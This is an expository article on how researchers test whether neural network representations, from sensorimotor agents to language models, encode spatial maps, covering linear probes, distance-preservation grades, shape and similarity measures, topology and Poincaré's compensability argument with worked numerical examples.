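# Interpreting learned representations as spatial maps: when neural embeddings recover the geometry of the world they were trained on

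## What it means for a network to hold a map

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. The vector of activations it assigns to an input, a place or a word is its *representation* of that thing (many papers say *embedding*). Researchers have found that representations in quite different kinds of network carry spatial information, though the networks were never trained to give locations. They have worked out where a camera stood from the activations of a network trained to predict camera images, and where a city lies from those of a network trained to predict text.

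The claim that such a network holds a map of its world can mean several things, some much weaker than others. Most of the disagreement in the field is about which of these meanings the evidence supports.

### Where the idea comes from

People were asking how a mind could get the notion of space from sensations long before neural networks existed. Later work on simulated agents took up the French mathematician Henri Poincaré's version of the question. "Sensations by themselves have no spatial character," he wrote in *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1898). His example is a man with a single eye that cannot move. Images fall on four points of his retina, A, B, C and D. If he could move the eye, he could tell that the distances AB and CD were equal when one small movement carried the image at A to C and the image at B to D. Since he can't, the question of whether they are equal has no meaning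 for him. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré concluded that the concept of space comes from the laws by which sensations follow one another, and that a motionless being could never acquire it because it could not undo an outside change by moving.

The word "map" came from psychology. In 1948 Edward Tolman, an American behaviourist who studied rats in mazes, wrote that a rat's brain turns incoming stimuli into something like a map, which then guides its route. Textbooks usually present this "cognitive map" as the discovery of an inner representation, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's maps were metaphors within behaviourism, like the diagrams of causal influences he had drawn since the 1930s, and that he hardly mentioned them again in the remaining twelve years of his career. On this account, the literal sense dates from the 1970s and comes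 mainly from the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose theory concerned neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire when a rat is in one particular place. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, describe a set of place representations with links that encode the distance and direction between places. An animal with such a map can head for somewhere it cannot currently see, by whatever route is open.

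O'Keefe and Nadel thought that the brain must have an innate Euclidean framework, as Kant had held, and they placed Poincaré in the opposing group, who derive space from experience. This is a little unfair to Poincaré, who opens his 1898 essay by saying that the mind builds the notion of space from elements already in it, and that experience is only the occasion for doing so. The dispute over what is innate helps explain why artificial networks are interesting, since their builders know what they put in.

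### Three networks without coordinates

Three experiments serve as running examples. One, from *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019), simulates a camera on a moving three-segment arm in a room full of random objects. Three motor values set the arm's posture, which determines the camera's position in a horizontal plane. The network predicts the next image from the current image (16 by 16 colour pixels, so 768 numbers), the current motor values and the motor values of the next posture. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. The objective contains no term about space, and the data do not include the camera's position. The representation studied is a short vector, usually of three numbers, which a part of the network called the encoder computes from each set of motor values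 alone, without the image.

The second network comes from *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding* (Gornet and Thomson, 2023). An agent moves through a landscape built in the video game Minecraft, 40 by 65 units in size, with a cave, a forest and a bridged river that limits the ways across. A separate path-finding program chooses the routes. The network receives the series of images along a route and predicts the next one. It does not receive the agent's coordinates or heading. Unlike the arm's network, it also gets no record of the agent's movements.

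The last case is a language model, which learns about places only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of models from Meta trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Coordinates are absent here in a weaker sense than in the earlier cases, because the training text contains many remarks about where places are, and some of it presumably includes latitudes. But no part of the training objective singles out location or rewards the model for arranging places in its activations as they lie on the globe. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through the models, including "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and saved the activations at the last token of each name.

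### From the world to the activations

Behind each input stands a *world state*, the true configuration that produced it: the position of the camera, the position and heading of the walking agent, the location of the city. When the learner never observes the world state directly, statisticians call it a *latent variable*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, lay out the route from world to network as a chain. An observation function α takes the world state *w* to an input, and the earlier layers of the network, *f*₁, take the input to activations. Joined together they make the *world-to-representation map*:

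$$h(w) = f_1(\alpha(w))$$

For the walking agent, α is the optics that determine which pixels it receives at a given position and heading. For the arm's encoder, α is a reading of the motors. For the language model, α is little more than the convention of calling a place by its name. The string "Los Angeles" contains almost nothing about the city's latitude of 34 degrees north, so any geography in the language model's *h* must come from the weights of *f*₁, learned by training on text.

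Some *h* always exists, even for a network with random weights, because the world determines the input and the input determines the activations. This holds as long as *w* includes everything that affects the input, which for the walking agent means the whole path so far, not just the current spot. Every network therefore "maps the world into its activations", and the interesting question is which properties of the world *h* preserves.

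Even modest properties can fail. Several postures of the arm put the camera in the same spot. If the encoder gives those postures different vectors, *h* is a function of posture but not of camera position. If it gives them the same vector, that is an empirical result. The language model can have the opposite problem and give different places the same vector. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, and the bare name is the same input for all of them, so *h* must send them to a single point. (Gurnee and Tegmark removed most such duplicates from their list of American places.) Beyond keeping places distinct, *h* might have the stronger property of keeping neighbours near each other, or the still stronger one of preserving distances.

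There is a simple argument that training need not preserve any of this. If a trained network's representation were a perfect floor plan of a room, we could cut the plan into squares, shuffle them, and have the next layer begin by putting them back in order. The outputs would not change, so neither would the training error. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, make the general point that all ways of computing the right answers score equally well on the task, whether they compute the true world state along the way, a garbled version of it, or neither.

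Something other than accuracy has to break the tie. One candidate is a bias towards simple functions, since the shuffled floor plan would be hard for a network of ordinary layers to unscramble. Zhang and colleagues analyse such a bias, measuring a computation's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its stages. They prove that, for a single task, going straight from input to answer is never more complex than going through the latent variables. With many tasks, going through the latent variables can be simpler overall, because the shared representation is counted only once and each task it simplifies reduces the total. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz proposed a different tie-breaker, better prediction in unfamiliar surroundings. If two postures have produced identical images in every setting so far, an encoder that gives them the same vector lets the network apply what it learns from one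 posture in a new setting to the other.

### Reading a position with a linear probe

Researchers usually find out what *h* preserves with a *linear probe*. After training, they freeze the network and fit a linear regression from its activations to a quantity they already know, such as latitude. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

Suppose a network represents each town by just two activations, and the researcher fits a probe on towns A, B and C. The fit gives latitude = 30 + 10 × (activation 1) − 5 × (activation 2).

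| Town | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Probe's output | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| D (held out) | 3 | 1 | 55 | 53 |

The perfect match on A, B and C is worth nothing. The probe has three adjustable numbers and three towns to fit, so it would have matched any latitudes whatever, including false ones. The evidence is in town D, which played no part in the fit and where the probe is off by only two degrees. (One town is thin evidence, of course. A real test needs thousands.)

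The same worry applies at full scale, because a Llama-2 representation has between 4,096 and 8,192 activations and the probe has a weight for each. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore penalize large weights (ridge regression) and test the probe on names they left out of the fit. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explains about 91% of the variance in the held-out coordinates.

Keeping the probe simple matters as much as holding out data. Li and colleagues point out that if any function may serve as the readout, the claim that a network contains a model of the world becomes empty, because the output of any function of the activations could be called the "model". When a very complicated readout recovers something meaningful, such as latitude, it mostly shows that the information was in the input and that the network did not destroy it. Gornet and Thomson decode the walking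 agent's position with a second neural network instead of a linear probe. A decoder that flexible can recover position even from a badly distorted map, so its success shows that the activations contain the position but leaves open whether they are laid out anything like the landscape.

### Decoding, shape and use

Concluding from a successful probe that a network has a map conflates three questions that need different evidence.

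Position can be decoded from a network's activations if a readout predicts it well for held-out places. This shows that the activations contain information about position, but it may reveal little about what the network learned. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if the same kind of readout fails when applied directly to the input. If a linear regression on the raw pixels already gives the camera's position, finding it again in the activations does not show that training produced it.

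A probe can predict locations well even if the network's representations don't have the shape of the world, a difficulty Gurnee and Tegmark raise against their own result. Suppose a language model had a separate on-off feature for each country and no other geographic information. A probe could give each feature weights equal to the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, and so place every city at the centre of its country. It would score well, since most cities are fairly close to the centre of their country on a global scale. Yet in the activations, France would be exactly as far from Spain as from Japan. All the geometry would be in the probe's weights, which were fitted to the researcher's list of correct answers. To find out whether the network itself has the geometry, researchers have to compare distances among the representations or test the probe on regions left entirely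 out of the fit.

Activations can contain information that plays no part in the output, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, so finding a map-like shape in them does not show that the network uses it. The direct test is a *causal intervention*, in which researchers edit the activations, for instance to shift a city's apparent position, and check whether the model's answers change as they would if it used the map. Good performance cannot replace this test. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking it up in a stored table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game.

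The hippocampal map of O'Keefe and Nadel meets all three criteria by definition, because it encodes places and the distances and directions between them, and the animal uses it to navigate. An artificial network can meet some of the criteria without meeting the others. For example, the imaginary model with one feature per country might use those features whenever it has to say which country a city is in. Country membership would then be both decodable and used, but the features would not encode any distances or directions.

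## Decoding position, keeping neighbours, keeping distances

Several conditions on the world-to-representation map *h* lie between letting a probe decode position and preserving distances to scale. Here *d*(*w*, *w*′) is the distance between two places in the world, and *D*(*w*, *w*′) is the straight-line distance between their activation vectors.

| Grade | Condition on *h* | What it leaves open | What an agent could do with it |
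|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Some function *g* gives *g*(*h*(*w*)) = *w* | The whole arrangement of the vectors | Look up where it is, given a flexible enough readout |
| Linearly decodable | *w* = *A h*(*w*) + *b*, also at places outside the fit | Everything in the directions that *A* ignores | Read off its coordinates in a single layer |
| Topology preserved (homeomorphism) | *h* is continuous and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse | Lengths, angles, straightness | Find a connected route, detect a loop |
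| Affine | *h*(*w*) = *Mw* + *c*, where *M* loses no direction | Angles, and lengths in one direction relative to another | Find midpoints, continue a straight line, add up displacements |
| Conformal | Near each *w*, *D* = λ(*w*) · *d*, with the same λ in every direction | How the scale λ varies from place to place | Judge angles, compare short distances around one spot |
| Similarity | *D* = *c* · *d* for every pair of places | The unit of length | Choose the shortest of several routes |
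| Isometry | *D* = *d* for every pair | Only rotation, reflection and shift | Give a route's length in the world's own units |

Every similarity is both affine and conformal, and in two or more dimensions every map that is both is a similarity. Neither property implies the other. The Mercator map of the world is conformal, so a navigator can take compass bearings from it, but it shows Greenland as about the size of Africa, which is about fourteen times larger. Stretching a plane in one direction is affine but not conformal.

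Linear decodability and preserved topology also don't imply each other. If a network represents a corridor as a flat spiral of several turns, the topology survives, but no linear readout recovers position along the corridor. Conversely, a network could store position exactly in one activation and fill a hundred others with values that jump arbitrarily from place to place. A linear probe would then be perfect, though the vectors of neighbouring places would lie far apart. If *h* is continuous, a linear readout that is exact everywhere does guarantee the topology, because the readout is the continuous inverse that the definition requires. Real probes are only approximately right, so they don't guarantee it. A probe could do well on the imaginary language model with one feature per country even if the model's representation had a gap at every border.

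### Five places in a corridor

Here are four ways to encode five positions one metre apart, *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A *one-hot* code has five activations and switches on a different one for each position. A logarithmic code has the single activation log(1 + *x*). A half-circle code has two activations, cos(π*x*/4) and sin(π*x*/4), which put the positions at 45-degree steps along an arc. The last code is 3*x*.

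| Pair of positions | True distance | One-hot | log(1 + *x*) | Half circle | 3*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 6 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 12 |

Three common measures score these codes differently. The usual score for a probe is the share of variance it explains,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

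where the hats mark the probe's predictions and the bar marks the mean. To get a held-out score, fit the probe five times, each time without one of the positions, and predict the missing one.

Another measure is the correlation between the true and encoded distances over all ten pairs. Neuroscientists traditionally use a version called *representational similarity analysis*, which correlates the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*).

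*Procrustes* analysis compares the shapes directly. It centres both sets of points, turns one onto the other with the best rotation or reflection *Q* and the best scale *s*, and measures what is left over:

$$E = \min_{s,\,Q} \frac{\lVert X - sYQ \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

*X* holds the true positions and *Y* the encoded ones. Both are centred, and *X* is padded with zeros if it has fewer dimensions than *Y*. Some versions leave out the scaling. Basic Procrustes distance is sensitive to overall size (*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, 2023), so encoding *x* as 3*x* would register as an error.

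| Measure | One-hot | log(1 + *x*) | Half circle | 3*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe *R*², positions used in the fit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probe *R*², held-out positions | −0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of distances | undefined | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes error *E* | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The one-hot code gets a perfect score on the positions in the fit, since the probe can weight each activation separately. When position 4 is left out, the fit includes no data on its activation, and a probe with a slight penalty on large weights predicts 1.5 for that position, the average of the other four. All ten encoded distances are equal, so their correlation with the true distances is undefined.

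The logarithmic code keeps the positions in order on a straight line but squeezes the far end. It places positions 0 and 1 as far apart as positions 1 and 3. A probe fitted on positions 1 to 4 puts position 0 about 1.4 metres outside the corridor, a typical failure for probes tested outside the range they were fitted on.

The half circle does better than the logarithm on the correlation of distances but clearly worse on Procrustes error. Its one-metre steps all have the same length, and it never ranks a longer distance below a shorter one, so its rank correlation is a perfect 1. Its Procrustes error is higher because the bend takes the points off the line.

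Distances *along* the half circle are exactly proportional to distances in the world. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two representations is a smooth function *g* of the squared distance in the world, with *g*′(0) negative, and that this function is the same everywhere. Then any path in the representation is √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path in the world. For the half circle, *g*(*s*) = cos(π√*s*/4), which gives a factor of π/4, or 0.785 per metre. This matches the arc length between neighbouring positions. The straight line between the two ends has length 2.00, much shorter than the arc's 3.14.

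*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports an approximate isometry between a model's activations and its behaviour. The evidence is a strong correlation between distances measured along the two curved surfaces. This is a weaker claim than isometry as defined in the table of grades, because one surface may be a bent or rescaled version of the other.

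The bend can also be useful. Modell and colleagues argue that a curved code lets the next layer compute more with a weighted sum. The second activation of the half circle runs 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, so an agent could read its closeness to the middle of the corridor from that activation alone. No linear readout of 3*x* can do that. The one-hot code is the extreme case, because a linear readout of it can produce any function of position, but only if the readout has already been given the function's value at each place.

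### A plane stretched threefold

A corridor has only one direction, so any affine code of it is a similarity. In a plane, an affine code can stretch one direction more than another, which can change which of two points is nearer. Suppose a network encodes the point (*x*, *y*), measured in metres, as (3*x*, *y*), and an agent at (0, 0) can walk to a charger at (1, 0) or to another at (0, 2). The first charger is nearer, but its encoded distance is 3, against 2 for the second, so an agent that chose by encoded distance would walk to the farther charger.

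A linear probe would not reveal any of this, because it divides the first activation by three and leaves the second unchanged. Its *R*² is 1 on held-out places, however far they are outside the region used to fit it. It also recovers midpoints and straight lines. But the Procrustes error on an evenly spaced square grid is 0.20, because rotation and uniform scaling cannot undo the stretch.

Such stretches can easily arise. If a network keeps *x* in nine identical activations and *y* in one, its squared distances are 9(Δ*x*)² + (Δ*y*)², the same as in the stretched plane. No information is lost, and the next layer could compensate with smaller weights. Many researchers therefore prefer to ignore affine distortion. Williams and colleagues describe a version of Procrustes that first rescales each representation to have equal variance in all directions, so the stretched plane and the original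 count as the same shape. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's metric score for the simulated arm also ignores affine distortion, since a regression removes any affine map before they compare distances.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that if two representations have similar shapes, as measured by Procrustes distance, the best linear readouts from them will also be close on average. However, representations whose readouts are close on average need not have similar shapes.

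### Neighbours and holes

Researchers who care about topology more than distance often just compare lists of neighbours. For each of *n* places they list the *k* nearest in the world and the *k* nearest in the representation. If the two lists for place *i* have *o*ᵢ places in common, the average overlap (*mutual k-nearest neighbours*, or mKNN) is

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n}{nk}$$

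The score runs from 0 to 1. With a finite sample, a low score can come from distorted distances as well as from a change in topology. On a square grid with one-metre spacing, the four nearest neighbours of an interior point lie north, south, east and west. After the threefold east-west stretch, the four nearest are one and two steps away to the north and south, so the overlap drops to a half even though the stretch is a homeomorphism.

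*Persistent homology* detects larger features. According to Modell and colleagues, a homeomorphism preserves the number of connected pieces, the holes and the branching points. *Betti numbers* count some of these. *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology* (Dabaghian, Mémoli and colleagues, 2012) uses *b*₀ for the number of separate pieces, *b*₁ for the number of loops around a hole, and *b*₂ for the number of hollow interiors, like the inside of a football. An ordinary corridor has *b*₀ = 1 and *b*₁ = 0. A corridor that runs all the way round a courtyard has *b*₁ = 1, as does a room with a pillar in the middle.

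Separate points have no loops, but persistent homology can detect a loop in the shape they were sampled from. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) explain how in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. The method grows a ball around every point at the same rate and tracks the shape that the balls make together. If the points came from a ring, the balls at some radius join into a closed band with a hole in it (the loop's *birth*), and at a larger radius they fill the hole (its *death*). The difference between the two radii is the loop's *persistence*. Small accidental gaps between points also make loops, but these usually vanish soon after they appear, so a loop that persists much longer than the rest probably reflects the shape that the points came from.

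The method needs only the distances among the vectors, so it is useful when nobody knows the true positions, as can happen with recordings from brain cells. But it ignores which vector belongs to which place, so a ring of vectors has a loop even if the places sit around it in a scrambled order. In the corridor example, both the one-hot code and 3*x* go from five pieces to one in a single step, without ever forming a loop. Their records of births and deaths are identical apart from scale, although 3*x* keeps every distance ratio and the one-hot code keeps none. Betti numbers also can't distinguish a corridor from an empty hall, because both are one piece with no holes.

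High-dimensional noise is a more practical problem. Damrich and colleagues placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. Noise alone puts two points about √(2 × 50) × 0.25 = 2.5 apart, which is more than the diameter of the circle. All distances become similar, and the true loop can't be distinguished from spurious ones. Nearest neighbours still carry some information, so they recovered the loop by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance by how readily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another.

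### Comparing two networks

To ask whether two networks have the same map, researchers compare them with each other instead of with the world. Their activations don't correspond one to one, and may differ in number. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, avoids the difficulty by comparing the similarities among examples. With the rows of *X* and *Y* holding two networks' centred activations for the same examples, its linear form is

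$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with an F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching it in one direction does not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicated activations change the score as well, which is the nine-copies case again.

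Kornblith and colleagues chose not to use a measure unaffected by every linear map because they prove that any such measure gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as examples, barring degenerate cases. For example, the one-hot code has five activations for five places, so a linear map can move the points anywhere, including into the layout of the corridor or any scrambled version of it.

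CKA can also be misleading for wide representations. Compared with the true corridor, the codes score 1.00 (3*x*), 0.95 (logarithm), 0.94 (half circle) and 0.50 (one-hot). The one-hot score comes entirely from having many dimensions and few examples, not from moderate agreement with the corridor. Shuffling the positions of the one-hot code gives exactly 0.50 again.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is a serious problem in the literature on whether large models converge on a shared representation of the world. Wider networks score higher by chance, and so do deeper ones, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score. Their correction shuffles the pairing of examples many times, repeats the whole procedure each time, including the search over layers,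 and counts only the part of the score above what shuffled data reach. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between vision and language models in CKA and similar measures disappeared. The models' representations still shared neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours no longer agreed.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison mixes up two contrasts, local against global and neighbours against distances. They added a global measure that ignores lengths. It connects all the examples in each model with the shortest possible network of *n* − 1 links, then counts how many links two models share. These are also the links at which pieces merge in persistent homology. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN, and agreement on both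 measures remained after the correction. They then gave less weight to shared neighbours whose distances differed between the two models. The local score fell to 39% of its original value when a 10% mismatch removed roughly two thirds of a neighbour's weight, and to 6% when a 1% mismatch removed that much.

Some fall was inevitable, and 1% is a very strict standard. The better evidence is that larger models' tendency to agree more also weakened as the standard tightened. But agreement between networks is indirect evidence about the world, because two networks could share the same distortion.

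### What a probe can establish

Researchers fit a probe using the true coordinates, so its success on held-out places shows only that the activations contain position in a form one layer could use. This is little evidence about the other directions, often thousands of them, in which the representation may vary. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks on different geometric questions about the same 5,075 cities, identified only by arbitrary codes. The cities formed thread-like arrangements in networks trained on distances, a sheet in those trained on angles, and scattered fragments in those trained on compass directions. Linear probes still recovered coordinates from most of the networks, and Park comments that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

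In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representation it reads. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while probes with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probes and 4.5 for the more flexible ones, so by this measure very little of what the flexible probes learned was specific to grammar.

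*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) soon applied this idea to geography. It shuffled the targets among places, retrained the probe, and reported the real probe's reduction in error relative to this control. The control adds less for coordinates than it did for words, though. Hewitt and Liang's random labels were learnable because the same words recurred in the test data. When each place appears in the data only once, a probe can't predict the random location assigned to a new place, so an ordinary held-out test already rules out memorization.

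Control tasks assume that success on random labels can come only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a prompting method that had looked the most selective in its other experiments learned random labels with 74% accuracy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents control tasks as the baseline for a probe. Newer versions test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether states from a language model's written reasoning will help when researchers transplant them. Earlier states helped more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. The same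 method would work for a map. If researchers shuffle coordinates only among cities in the same country, a probe that has found only the country will do no better on the real coordinates than on the shuffled ones.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that using only linear probes doesn't settle the question of capacity, because a wide enough network can make position linearly decodable without any training. They fed points from a square, in a scrambled form, to a network with random weights. By a width of about 100 activations, a linear probe recovered position almost perfectly. An untrained copy of the network is therefore an important baseline, and random labels are not a substitute for it.

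They also propose running the regression in reverse, predicting all the activations from position and measuring how much of their variance position explains. At a width of 1,024, where forward *R*² was near 1 in every case, reverse *R*² was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained to report position, and 0.99 when training also penalized large weights. For the corridor codes, reverse *R*² is one minus the Procrustes error, so the one-hot code gets 0.25. For the stretched plane it is 1, because the whole representation is an affine image of the world. Reverse *R*² therefore tests for affine recovery, and even a perfect score does not show that the representation preserves distances.

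On a real vision model, the two directions give quite different results. Kutluozen and colleagues drew thousands of scenes with four people and two animals, and probed Meta's DINOv3, which was trained on unlabelled images, for the twelve numbers that fix their positions. The forward probe explained 88% of the variance in position. In the other direction, position explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, though still well above the 2% for an untrained copy. In larger versions of the model, positions could be decoded more accurately but explained a smaller share of the variance in the activations.

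Given that last result, a low reverse score doesn't necessarily mean a model has no map. A model that also represents colour, posture and drawing style will score low even if its map of positions is excellent, and a faithful map on a curved surface will score lower because of the curvature. Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

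## What space leaves in an agent's sensations

An agent that has only its motor commands and sensations doesn't know where anything is, unlike a researcher fitting a probe. It can learn about space only if space makes the two vary together in some regular way. Poincaré proposed such a regularity, and since 2003 a small group of researchers, mostly in Paris, has turned his idea into mathematics that a simulated agent can use. With the usual form of this mathematics, the agent can recover topology and straight lines but not distances.

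### Poincaré's argument

Poincaré starts from the claim that sensations do not have the structure of space. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2012), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, summarise his 1895 essay as saying that the space of all possible nerve signals has a different number of dimensions from geometric space and is neither uniform nor the same in all directions. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that slides two light sensors along a line among five lamps. The two readings trace a curve as the sensors move, but the same movements trace a completely different curve if the lamps are elsewhere.

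The premise is a little too strong, though. Both curves are one-dimensional, like the line itself, and as long as a curve does not cross itself, neighbouring points on it come from neighbouring positions. Sensations within one unchanging environment can therefore have the topology of space, but nearly everything else about the curve depends on the lamps.

Poincaré next argued that an agent can cancel some changes in its sensations by moving. If a red ball rolls a metre away, its image shrinks, and the agent can get the old image back by walking a metre after it. Poincaré called such changes *compensable*. If the ball turns blue, no movement will restore the old image. An agent can therefore separate changes of place from other changes without knowing beforehand what a place is.

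A change in pupil size is harder to classify. Narrowing the pupil dims the image, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz list a change of camera aperture among the non-spatial changes. This is right if the light outside never varies. But if a cloud crosses the sun and the agent widens its pupil until the image is as bright as before, it has cancelled a change in the environment by its own action, so by Poincaré's test the cloud caused a displacement. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) accept this in *Discovering space*. They write that an agent that controls the sensitivity of its sensors would acquire brightness as an extra "spatial" dimension, and that this would serve it well, because it can deal with brightness just as it deals with position. This is a fair defence of the agent, but it means that compensability picks out something broader than space.

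The test can also miss parts of space. An agent that cannot move cannot cancel any sensory change, so it cannot tell a ball rolling from a ball turning blue. An agent that can move only within a plane would mistake an object's approach from outside the plane for a change in the object itself, much as we see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a solid that keeps changing shape. The result also depends on how objects in the environment move. In the simulations in *Discovering space*, objects shift but never turn, so the agent has no rotation to compensate for and classes the rotation of its own sensor as non-spatial.

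A more practical problem is that usually only one thing moves in a real room. If the agent follows the ball, the image of everything else shifts, so the agent never fully recovers its earlier sensation. Laflaquière and colleagues avoid this by simulating a single rigid object. They suggest that a more realistic agent could look for compensation within a small part of its visual field. It could also use its own walking, which shifts all the surroundings at once relative to its body.

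Poincaré then says that compensable changes form a mathematical *group*, which roughly means that any two of them in succession amount to another one, and that each has an opposite that undoes it. The shifts and turns of a rigid body form a group, but those an agent can carry out do not quite form one, because its reach is limited. It may be able to compensate for a shift of one metre but not for two such shifts in a row. Terekhov and O'Regan (2013) make the same point about their simulated agent in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*. The group is therefore an extrapolation from the combinations that the agent can try.

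The last premise is that the group does not depend on what the environment contains. Following a ball for a metre takes the same steps as following a chair for a metre. A particular room might mislead the agent, for instance if its two halves look alike, so Laflaquière and colleagues count a change as spatial only if the equivalence holds in every environment. Terekhov and O'Regan tested the premise with an agent that moves a small retina around inside its body and looks at lamps. After each shift of the scene, the agent lists the pairs of retina positions that give the same sensation before and after. A list made with lamps in a circle could also account for the same shift of a square, a triangle or a star.

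The agent doesn't have to know in advance which changes are rigid. In the published version of the paper, *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), Terekhov and O'Regan report pilot runs in which the scene could also stretch. Stretching produced less than 3% as many matches as a pure shift, and these few depended heavily on the particular scene. A simple rule that discards short lists of matches would remove them.

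If all this holds, the agent can define "the same place" and "the same displacement" through its own movements, without referring to any particular thing it sees, which is in effect Poincaré's conclusion. The pupil example qualifies this, because "space" here includes every kind of variation that the agent and its surroundings share.

### Counting the shared dimensions

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned compensability into arithmetic. Consider only tiny changes around one posture in one environment. The changes in sensation that the body can cause by itself fill a flat space of *m* dimensions. Those that the environment can cause by itself fill one of *e* dimensions, and those that the two can cause together fill one of *b* dimensions. A change that lies in both of the first two spaces is one that either side could produce, so either side could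 also cancel it. Linear algebra gives the dimension *d* of this overlap:

$$d = m + e - b$$

For example, an eye in a flat world can shift in two directions, turn, and adjust its pupil. It looks at a board with many lamps, and the board can also shift and turn. One lamp slides along a groove in the board, and another changes colour.

| What varies in the image | Eye alone | Board alone | Both together |
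|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the board relative to the eye | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orientation of the board relative to the eye | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall brightness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Place of the sliding lamp on the board | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour of the other lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The count is 4 + 5 − 6 = 3, corresponding to two shifts and a turn. The count is also as expected in the hard cases. If the board has a dimmer switch for all its lamps, *e* rises to 6 while *b* stays the same, so the count is 4 + 6 − 6 = 4, with brightness as the extra dimension. For an eye that cannot turn, the count is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. For an eye that can only adjust its pupil, it is 1 + 5 − 6 = 0, so that eye has no space.

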